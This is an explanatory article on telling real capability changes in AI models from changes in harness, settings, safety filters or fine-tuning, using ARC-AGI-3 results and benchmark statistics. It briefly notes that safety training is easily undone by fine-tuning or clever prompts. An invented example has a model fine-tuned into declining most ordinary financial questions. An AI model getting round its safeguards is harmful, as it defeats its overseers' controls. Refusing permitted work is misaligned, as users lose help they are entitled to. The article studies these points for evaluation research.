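# Measuring capability change when only a model's interface or fine-tuning changes

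## What does it mean for a model's capability to change?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI (2022) said at the launch that ChatGPT was based on a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. OpenAI had then trained that model further on dialogues and added a web page where anyone could type a question. According to a press account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days.

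Between the model of early 2022 and the product of November, OpenAI added dialogue training. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network to score replies. It then trained the chatbot over several rounds to give higher-scoring replies. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

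Two members of the team discussed the result in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). John Schulman thought the "raw technical capabilities, as assessed by standard benchmarks" did not differ substantially between the models, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Liam Fedus noted that ChatGPT shared its underlying language model with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had earlier trained to follow instructions, but he thought the conversational data had helped a great deal.

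Outside tests mostly support Schulman. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, compared six OpenAI models on 21 datasets of language tasks. The chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, did about as well as its non-chat predecessor on most tasks and worse on three. In one test, models had to judge a reviewer's opinion of a laptop feature. Without worked examples, the base model of the GPT-3.5 series got about 93% right, the chat model 86% and its non-chat predecessor 84%. These figures are rough because Ye and colleagues tested the base model on only 100 items per dataset. Also, gpt-3.5-turbo was a later model than the one OpenAI launched in November, and possibly a smaller one. Even so, the results don't appear to show an increase in ability comparable to the increase in use.

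So whether AI became more capable that November depends on what "capable" means. The same question comes up whenever a system's score changes while its pretrained network stays the same. It has become a practical question because developers change a network's surrounding software and later training far more often than they build a new network.

### The layers of a deployed system

The core of a model is its pretrained weights, the billions of numbers set during the first and longest stage of training. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe this core as a mathematical function. It takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its only output is a score for every token in its vocabulary. A model that has been through only this stage, called a pretrained model or base model, is awkward to use. When Ye and colleagues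 removed the closing word "Answer" from their prompts, GPT-3's base model often stopped giving usable answers.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal reinforces the behaviour that went well. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training, of any length, that changes an existing model's weights.

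A system also has sampling and reasoning settings. The network only returns a score for each possible next token, and the system has to pick one. It can always take the top-scoring token, or it can draw at random with the odds weighted by score. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick lower-scoring tokens. Many recent models also have a setting for how much they reason before they answer.

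The harness is the software around all this that supplies prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. ChatGPT's original chat window was a simple harness. An agent, a system that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, needs a more complex one, and designs differ a lot. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two harnesses for tool use. One has a prompt of about 200 words that only specifies the output format. The other has a prompt of about 2,000 words that includes worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning. The harness also has to parse the model's output. If a tool request contains a stray comma, a strict harness records a failure, while a lenient one fixes the error and continues.

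The outermost layer is the safety filters, which check requests and replies and can stop either. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved users, lacked some of those filters. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity, but Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when the company tested it with the filters set to block flagged requests outright. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same pattern for Anthropic's current pair, on sale since November.

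An interface change alters the settings, the harness or the filters, but not the weights. A fine-tuning change alters the weights through more post-training and may leave everything else unchanged. ChatGPT involved both, which is one reason nobody can tell from its success how much each contributed. Users often cannot tell which kind of change they are seeing, because companies keep much of the software around the model hidden.

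What counts as part of a model is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat everything else, including tokenization, as background conditions. But they allow that a feature which stays fixed in every test might as well count as part of the model, and that a sufficiently elaborate harness amounts to a new model. On their view, fine-tuning produces a second model with its own abilities, so strictly speaking it never changes what the original model can do. People who ask whether ChatGPT or Claude has improved are comparing different models released under the same product name.

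### Three meanings of capability

Capability can mean at least three things in this setting: observed, elicited and latent capability, though writers use different names for them.

Observed capability is what a system does in one configuration, meaning one model in one harness with fixed settings and resource limits. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar tasks, because one failed item may come from an unlucky sample, an ambiguous question or an answer the marking software misread.

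Elicited capability is the best the model does under a stated amount of elicitation, meaning effort spent getting it to show what it can do. This second notion is useful for the same reason that cognitive scientists have long separated competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity comes out on one occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs simply because the wording confused her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model may likewise be unable to answer such a test in the required format, yet still show the competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible completions. ChatGPT's launch post reports that the chatbot could claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing.

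Latent capability is what the weights could do after a little further training. (Elicitation can include training, but training changes the weights, so it is cleaner to treat it separately.) "A little" has to be given as a number, because with enough training a network could learn almost anything and the term would be meaningless. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a model learns a skill with very little computation compared with its original training, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability, and that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to draw out. It is still disputed how much of what fine-tuning achieves comes from drawing out existing abilities. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert argues that most of it does.

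An invented example shows how the three can differ. Suppose a company sells a model that adds up invoices, and an outside tester has 100 invoices with known totals. The marking software accepts only a bare number. In January the product gets 40 right. Many of its failures are sentences that contain the right total, and others are arithmetic errors. For elicitation, the tester allows one engineer one day to write prompts and attach a calculator, which raises the score to 75. For further training, the tester allows 200 solved invoices in addition to the engineer's day, which raises the score to 80.

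In March the company ships a new harness with a calculator and an instruction to reply with only the number. In June, after a complaint, it fine-tunes the model to be cautious about financial questions, and the model starts declining most of them.

| | Observed | Elicited (one engineer-day) | Latent (plus 200 solved invoices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, original product | 40 | 75 | 80 |
| March, new harness | 74 | 75 | 80 |
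| June, cautious fine-tuning | 20 | 30 | 80 |

The March release improves capability by 34 points in the observed column and doesn't change it in the other two. Most customers would call it a big improvement, but a customer who had already attached her own calculator would notice little difference. The June release badly damages the product's performance, and the engineer can no longer restore it with prompts, but fine-tuning on 200 solved invoices does. A buyer has therefore lost the capability, while someone with a copy of the weights can recover it in an afternoon.

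An elicited score depends as much on what the tester allows as on the model. If the tester had banned calculators in January and permitted them in March, the score would also have risen, even with the same network. This makes an elicited score hard to compare with any other unless the tester reports what was allowed.

### Succeeding if it tried

Philosophers have long asked what makes it true that someone *can* do something she is not doing. One traditional answer is that she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this answer to machines. Roughly, a model is capable of a task when it "would reliably succeed" at it if it "tried".

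Harding and Sharadin use an imaginary man called Kevin to explain why their account of capability refers to trying. Kevin may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he could fail even though he has the skill. He could also succeed without it, if he had seen the same vases before and memorised the labels, or if he was sorting them by condition and the forgeries happened to be the battered ones. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning practitioners use a simpler definition, that a model can do something if there is *some* set of conditions in which it reliably does it. Under this definition, Kevin can still have the skill if he fails in bad light, but he would also be wrongly credited with it if he had memorised the labels. Memorised answers are also a problem when testing models trained on much of the internet.

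Their notion of trying is a thin one that doesn't require a mind. An output counts as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of the output. They test this by checking that the output changes when a relevant detail changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. For example, if a model returns 57 for the sum of 23 and 34 because it is trying to add, its output should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is rephrased. A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question would still print 57 for 24 and 34, which shows that it was never adding. In the full procedure, an evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks whether the remaining ones reliably succeed under at least one set.

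This definition lets Harding and Sharadin sort changes by whether they affect how often a model attempts a task or how often its attempts succeed. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps get the model to attempt the right task. Asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They argue that RLHF aimed at harmful content mostly makes attempts rarer without changing how likely they are to succeed, and they note that a little fine-tuning easily undoes it and clever prompts get around it. A perfect safety filter would only mask an ability, so the model would still have it but the combined system of model and filter would not. By that reasoning, when Anthropic switched on the blocking filters, the product lost its hacking ability but Fable 5 did not. Some test designers have adopted the definition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025),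 for example, uses it along with the distinction between competence and performance.

Harding and Sharadin raise a well-known objection to accounts like theirs. If fine-tuning stopped a model from ever attempting hate speech under any prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Yet it seems natural to say that the training had removed the ability. The human version is a person who would manage something if she tried but is psychologically unable to try.

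Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) offer a possible repair in *Agentive Modals*. On their theory, a person can do something if some action is practically available to her and she would do the thing if she tried that action. Harding and Sharadin suggest that, for a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that would count as performing it. Philosophers disagree about whether the repair succeeds even for people. It is awkward for models because likelihood comes in degrees. If a model would attempt the forbidden task once in ten million samples, whether it "can" do the task depends on how many samples someone is prepared to draw. This reintroduces an allowance for effort, which the original definition did without.

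The clause about *some* set of conditions has the same problem, because nobody can search every possible prompt. A tester can show that a model has an ability by finding conditions that bring it out, but if the search fails, the tester can rule out the ability only up to the effort spent looking. The conditional account helps define what testers are trying to elicit, but it gives no rule for when to stop searching.

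### What a benchmark score belongs to

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a system got right. During the test, software turns each task into a prompt, the network scores possible next tokens, the sampling settings determine how those scores become text, the harness carries out any tool requests, and a final program extracts and marks the answer. "This model scores 72%" is therefore shorthand for saying that this particular configuration of model, harness, settings, limits and filters got 72% of these tasks right.

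Anthropic has in effect shown that a model's score can change while its weights stay the same. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 introduces them as "two configurations" of one model, and their weights are identical. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reported that Anthropic listed both in the same table of results, and that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Fable's filters had reacted to tasks that, according to paddo, involved no hacking.

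A benchmark's name is a weak guide to what its scores measure. In work described by Cambridge Judge Business School, researchers rated test tasks on 18 dimensions, such as attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. They found that benchmarks often test abilities their designers didn't mean to test.

Researchers disagree about how to compare two models if scores belong to configurations. Zhu and colleagues want testers to hold everything outside the model fixed, as testers of graphics cards do. A card cannot run without a motherboard, a processor and driver software, so testers put every card in the same machine and refuse to compare results from different machines. Harding and Sharadin reject the parallel demand that prompts be held fixed. They argue that the same conditions can hold back one model more than another, as the same exam room might suit one candidate and not the next,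 so a fair comparison requires finding the conditions in which each model does best.

Testing models in a shared harness measures their observed capability in a common configuration, while testing each in a tailored harness measures something close to elicited capability. To compare a single model before and after fine-tuning, a tester can run the old and new weights in the same harness, then spend the same number of hours tailoring a harness to each version. If a gap appears in the shared harness but disappears after tailoring, the versions differ in how readily they show the ability, at least for anyone who has those hours to spend.

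## Why can the same weights get very different scores?

In 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark showed unusually clearly how much a model's score can differ between a shared harness and a tailored one. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in another, with the same weights and reasoning setting. The main difference between the runs was how much of its earlier work the model could still access.

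### How the games work

In the games of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions, watch what changes, guess what counts as winning, and use what they learned in one level to get through the next. The foundation reported that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems of March 2026 scored below 1%. It published 25 of the games, uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 for a competition.

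The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful human needs h actions to finish a level and the model takes a actions, the model earns (h/a)² for that level, with a cap for models that beat the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and one that takes four times as many earns about 6%. The harness ends the attempt at 5h actions. Later levels also count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the first level of a six-level game is worth 1/21 of the total, or about 5%.

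These rules make the score very sensitive to memory. A model that keeps relearning how a game works wastes actions, and the squaring increases the penalty. Forgetting also lowers the score most late in a game, when there is the most to remember and the levels carry the most weight.

### What the model could still see

A reasoning model first produces private reasoning, which users usually don't see, and then a visible reply. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the visible reply had to contain the next action, and the prompt included the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The harness discarded the private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and any notes it had put in its replies, but it lost the plans and inferences behind them unless it had written those down too.

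The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 frames. Games can run much longer. ARC Prize's replays of Astra include notes from frame 708 of one game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model in July 2026, had to work out the game afresh before each action, so it spent a long time on every move and made little progress. OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can use it at the next move. When the conversation gets too long, compaction summarises it instead of dropping old messages, and the model continues from the summary.

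On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. It also produced about one-sixth as many output tokens, so the new harness didn't raise the score simply by letting the model think for longer. Sol thought less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

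OpenAI was testing its own model, and its headline figures combine the two settings, so they don't show how much each contributed. The 38.3% also isn't directly comparable with Sol's official score of 7.8%, which comes from the semi-private games. It isn't clear which set is easier. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Sol's results in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the description in *ARC-AGI-3* better.

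The experiment also complicates an earlier diagnosis. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays of two models that had both scored below 1% and attributed the failures to the models. In a game with mirrored movement, for example, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept returning to theories about Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A player who lost their train of thought at every move might behave in roughly the same way. This evidence is indirect, though, because the GPT-5.5 analysis used a mode meant to draw out fuller descriptions of the model's thinking.

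Other failures in the same analysis look like real mistakes by the model. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game with a wrong theory of what a click did, kept using that theory in the second level and never recovered. Better memory would not have helped, because it would only have preserved the wrong theory.

### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's new Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's developer supplies, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs on the semi-private games for every reasoning setting. The last column below is the difference between the two scores.

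| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only about 3 in the adapter, partly because the adapter scores are already close to 100% and have little room to rise. The best score, 99.9%, came at high effort rather than maximum, but ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so a difference of a point or so could easily be chance.

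Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. One possible explanation, based on the prompt, is that with private reasoning off, any working has to go into the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of the working probably moves into private reasoning, which the harness then deletes. At higher settings, the model may reason enough at each move to make up for the loss. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation. It is consistent with the run without reasoning being the most expensive of the twelve, since long replies that stay in the conversation are expensive, but slow play would also have raised the cost. Comparing the length of the visible replies at each setting would help to settle the question.

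Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. A model set to "none" can still think in its visible replies, so this doesn't show that memory matters more than thinking. The result may be more useful for identifying which memory feature raised the score. With no private reasoning, there should be little for the adapter to retain, so most of its 61-point gain at that setting probably came from compaction or some other difference between the two interfaces.

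Higher scores also came with lower costs, contrary to the usual expectation. Every adapter run cost less than every standard run, and within the adapter, each increase in effort lowered the cost further. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and each move requires processing the long history again. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

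However, Constantin's headline goes too far. If the harness alone had produced the 99.9%, the same two settings should have raised Sol's score close to 100%, but they raised it only to 38.3% (on the public games). In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% on the same semi-private set. Note-taking is one visible part of this large gap. Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms, and also recorded coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. A model that writes notes this good loses less when the harness deletes its reasoning. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, as much of the press did, mixes the improvement in the model with the change of harness.

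### A common interface or the provider's own?

ARC Prize designed its standard harness to give every provider's model the same minimal conditions. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and believes that such a future system should be able to solve the games this way. A common interface also makes it harder for a company to raise its score through engineering around the model.

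The foundation had hired researchers to write general-purpose harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. With one harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that scores from a special harness measure its designers' ingenuity, which doesn't transfer to games they haven't seen.

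That is a good argument against harnesses with built-in game strategies, but a much weaker one against retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no knowledge of the games and which OpenAI offers to all users of its application programming interface (API). Chollet made the same distinction when he replied to OpenAI's experiment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that all API users can switch on. He granted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought it tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

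OpenAI argues that a harness that deletes a model's reasoning puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for and that few customers would create on purpose. The company trains its models to reason privately before they reply. The reasoning stays in the conversation, and when the conversation gets too long, a summary takes over. ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, run the models the same way. OpenAI adds that it had previously traced a surprisingly low public score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

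Harding and Sharadin objected to fixing the test conditions because a common interface may suit some models better than others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, the official July comparison, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol 7.8%, partly measured the difference between interfaces. ARC Prize's policy is also to give people and machines the same test procedure, as nearly as it can. A person playing these games remembers why they made their last move, so the adapter seems closer to the human test in this respect than the standard harness does.

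But OpenAI has a commercial interest in the more flattering number, and its approach prevents testers from inspecting the reasoning that the model retains from one move to the next. If providers put more software behind their APIs, outsiders will find it hard to say what they are testing. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the most general harness ideas would end up inside the providers' products, as step-by-step reasoning did. That began as a way for outside researchers to prompt models and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

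Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of result, which seems right because they are useful for different purposes. The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays when its only lasting memory is what it writes in its replies, which makes it better for comparing providers under equal conditions. The 98.6% measures how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI built for it, which is more useful to someone planning to build a long-running agent on Astra. Both scores measure observed capability in a particular configuration. The 99.9% is the best of six reasoning settings, so it is closer to elicited capability. The 36-point gap between the two maximum-effort runs measures how much Astra relied on the adapter in these games, and isn't a measure of the weights alone.

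The choice of harness can even change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the foundation's December results that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably also with an adapter, which would put it behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a wider gap between the two setups than either model, scoring 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

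### Other ways an interface alters a score

ARC-AGI-3 is probably an extreme case, because long games without instructions depend so heavily on memory. An agent can also store memory outside its conversation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that, as it plays, writes to files the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and any scripts it might reuse. The files remain when the conversation has to restart. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a single graphics card and an open-source model.

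Tools let a model hand work to ordinary software. The makers of Strands, an open-source kit for building agents, gave Opus 5 a command line, text search and the ability to read and write files. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model completed every level of 25 games and wrote 734 scripts. Opus 5's official score of 30.16% comes from the semi-private games, so the difference between that and 99.95% is only a rough guide to what the tools added.

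Some of the gain also came from memory. The harness saves every board to a log, and the published code starts a new conversation for each batch of moves, so the model has to recover earlier information from the files. Deleting a model's reasoning seems to do much less harm when the model can store its results elsewhere. The Strands team presents its harness as the one developers use every day, although the code includes parts written for ARC-AGI-3, such as a file for queuing game actions. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness with a code sandbox, and it treats the result as the joint performance of model and tools, since its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

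A model can choose a good action and still score poorly because of how the harness reads its reply. According to *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, ARC Prize's harness accepts either an action's name in ordinary text or a structured command, and it prompts the model again if a structured command is invalid. A stricter harness would record a failure. The standard prompt also tells the model that the harness will carry out the last action in its reply, so a reply that chose one action and then ended by mentioning another might trigger the wrong one.

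Budgets limit how much a model can write, how long it can run and how much the tester will pay. ARC Prize sets a separate token limit for each model, and a model that reaches its limit while still reasoning may never give an answer. ARC Prize's current policy also caps the cost of an evaluation run at $10,000. All twelve Astra runs cost more than that, so strictly enforcing the cap would have ended them all early. The standard runs would have lost the most because they exceeded the cap by the most.

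Stopping rules can lower a model's score considerably, because the levels come in order and a model that the harness stops on level 2 never reaches the later levels, which count for most. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect of the five-times limit negligible because a level finished so slowly would earn almost nothing, but this accounts only for the points lost on that level. Suppose a model plays a five-level game at human speed except on level 2, where it needs six times the human number of actions to grasp a new rule. It scores 87% for the game if the harness lets it continue, but 7% if the harness stops it at five times. The rule therefore penalises models that learn slowly and then play well, and changing the limit from five times to ten could raise their scores considerably without any change in the weights.

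Finally, a model tends to do best in a harness like the one it trained in. OpenAI evidently thinks this matters for outside tests, because it gave METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, a setup guide for the Codex harness when METR assessed Sol. Developers can also fit the weights to the harness. Frieder's system records the agent's runs in its actual software for further training, and one ARC-AGI-3 submission switched to weights from reinforcement learning after six hours. Once training has shaped a model around a harness, the benefit of that harness depends partly on the weights. For example, compaction may help a model that learned to work from summaries much more than one that never saw them, so the gain measured on one model is a poor guide to the gain on another.

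## How can a real difference be told from chance?

ARC Prize ran each of Astra's configurations once. One run is enough to establish a gap of 36 points, but many changes to a harness or to post-training shift scores by much less, and scores also vary even when nothing has changed.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when the same configuration is run repeatedly. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings into twelve configurations, and ran each on the whole benchmark ten times. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one run and the average, ranged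 from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs is usually larger than the gap between two single runs, because ten runs have more chances to include an unusual score. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same configuration usually score within about 2 points of each other, and they differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty. But a developer who ran a benchmark ten times and published only the best result would, by luck, report a score about 2.3 points above the configuration's mean, on average.

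### Where the variation comes from

Much of this variation arises because the system draws each token at random. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but runs can still differ. Rounding in the arithmetic depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles together, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Every later token then depends on that choice. In one task from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 produced 93 identical tokens and then phrased the next step differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

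Temperature 0 can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness. Its results varied just as much between runs at both temperatures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and recommends averaging several answers to each question.

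The choice of tasks is another source of variation, and reruns can't reveal it. A system that gave exactly the same answers every time would show no spread at all, yet it might have scored higher or lower on 500 other tasks of the same kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two parts:

total variance = variance between tasks + average variance within a task

DeepSWE-preview's results in its other harness, R2E-Gym, show how much error comes from rerun variation and how much from the choice of tasks. It averaged 34.4% there, and the usual formula for a proportion gives a total standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. The standard deviation across reruns was 1.5 points. Since variances add, the choice of tasks must account for about another 1.5. More reruns would reduce only the error from rerun variation.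 The error from task choice matters to anyone estimating how well a system repairs software in general, but a company that cares only about one fixed list of jobs can ignore it.

Faulty tasks and faulty grading also add errors. For version 2.1 of its benchmark, Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks, and the largest gains came on tasks where agents had failed because of outdated components, unsuitable resource limits or badly specified instructions. Several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable. The connection between the tester and the model can also introduce errors. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes tests of open models through the companies that host them. Some hosts returned errors or cut replies short, and Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers. In one case the reasoning effort setting did not reach the host correctly, so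 the model performed the same at all three levels. A tester who missed this would have concluded that reasoning effort makes no difference.

Computing conditions matter most for agents, which install software and run programs as they work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, reports an experiment that varied the memory and processor limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Under the strictest of six settings, the system shut down any task that used more than the benchmark's recommended resources for it. Under the loosest, there was no limit. Removing the limit raised the score by 6 points, with a p-value below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no real effect.

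Raising resources from the recommended amount to three times that amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score hardly changed because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above three times, failures fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under tight limits, they ran out of memory before they began the solution, while models that wrote the mathematics from scratch could still succeed. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

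Unlike random decoding, a memory limit shifts the score in the same direction on every run, so reruns can't average it out and the tester has to match the limits across configurations. Anthropic's engineers also noticed, but didn't measure, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic. Someone who tests the old configuration on Monday night and the new one on Tuesday morning could mistake that variation for an improvement. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards unless the testers have documented and matched the conditions. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0, and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

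### Comparing two configurations task by task

Once the conditions match, the tester runs both configurations on the same tasks and records which ones each solves. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, configuration A solves 60 and configuration B solves 66:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 52 | 8 |
| A fails | 14 | 26 |

The 52 tasks that both solve and the 26 that both fail don't help to show which is better. The evidence is in the other 22. If A and B were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, who introduced it in 1947, gives the probability that 22 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 14. Let b be the number of tasks that only A solves, c the number that only B solves, m their sum and k the smaller of the two. The exact two-sided version is

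p = 2 × [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,k)] / 2^m

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of m. (If b and c are equal, p is 1.) Here m is 22 and k is 8, so p = 2 × 600,370 / 4,194,304, or about 0.29. Luck alone would produce a split this uneven 29% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, and with 22 disagreements B would need to win at least 17 of them, which is a lead of 12 points.

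The same totals could also be good evidence. If B had solved every task A solved plus six more, the split would be 0 to 6 and p would be 0.03. A reader who sees only "60%" and "66%" can't tell these cases apart, so testers should publish results for each task.

The exact test is cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test would raise a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios. The exact version averaged 2%, although the limit was 5%. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%. In the example, it gives a p-value of 0.21, which is still far from significant.

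A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be, so the tester also needs a standard error. For n tasks with one run each, the formulas with and without pairing are

paired: √[(b + c) − (c − b)²/n] / n = √(22 − 0.36) / 100 ≈ 4.7 points

unpaired: √[a(1 − a)/n + d(1 − d)/n] = √(0.0024 + 0.0022) ≈ 6.8 points

where a and d are the two scores, 0.60 and 0.66. Pairing helps because a task that is hard for one configuration is usually hard for the other, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With pairing it runs from about −3 to +15 points, and without pairing from −7 to +19.

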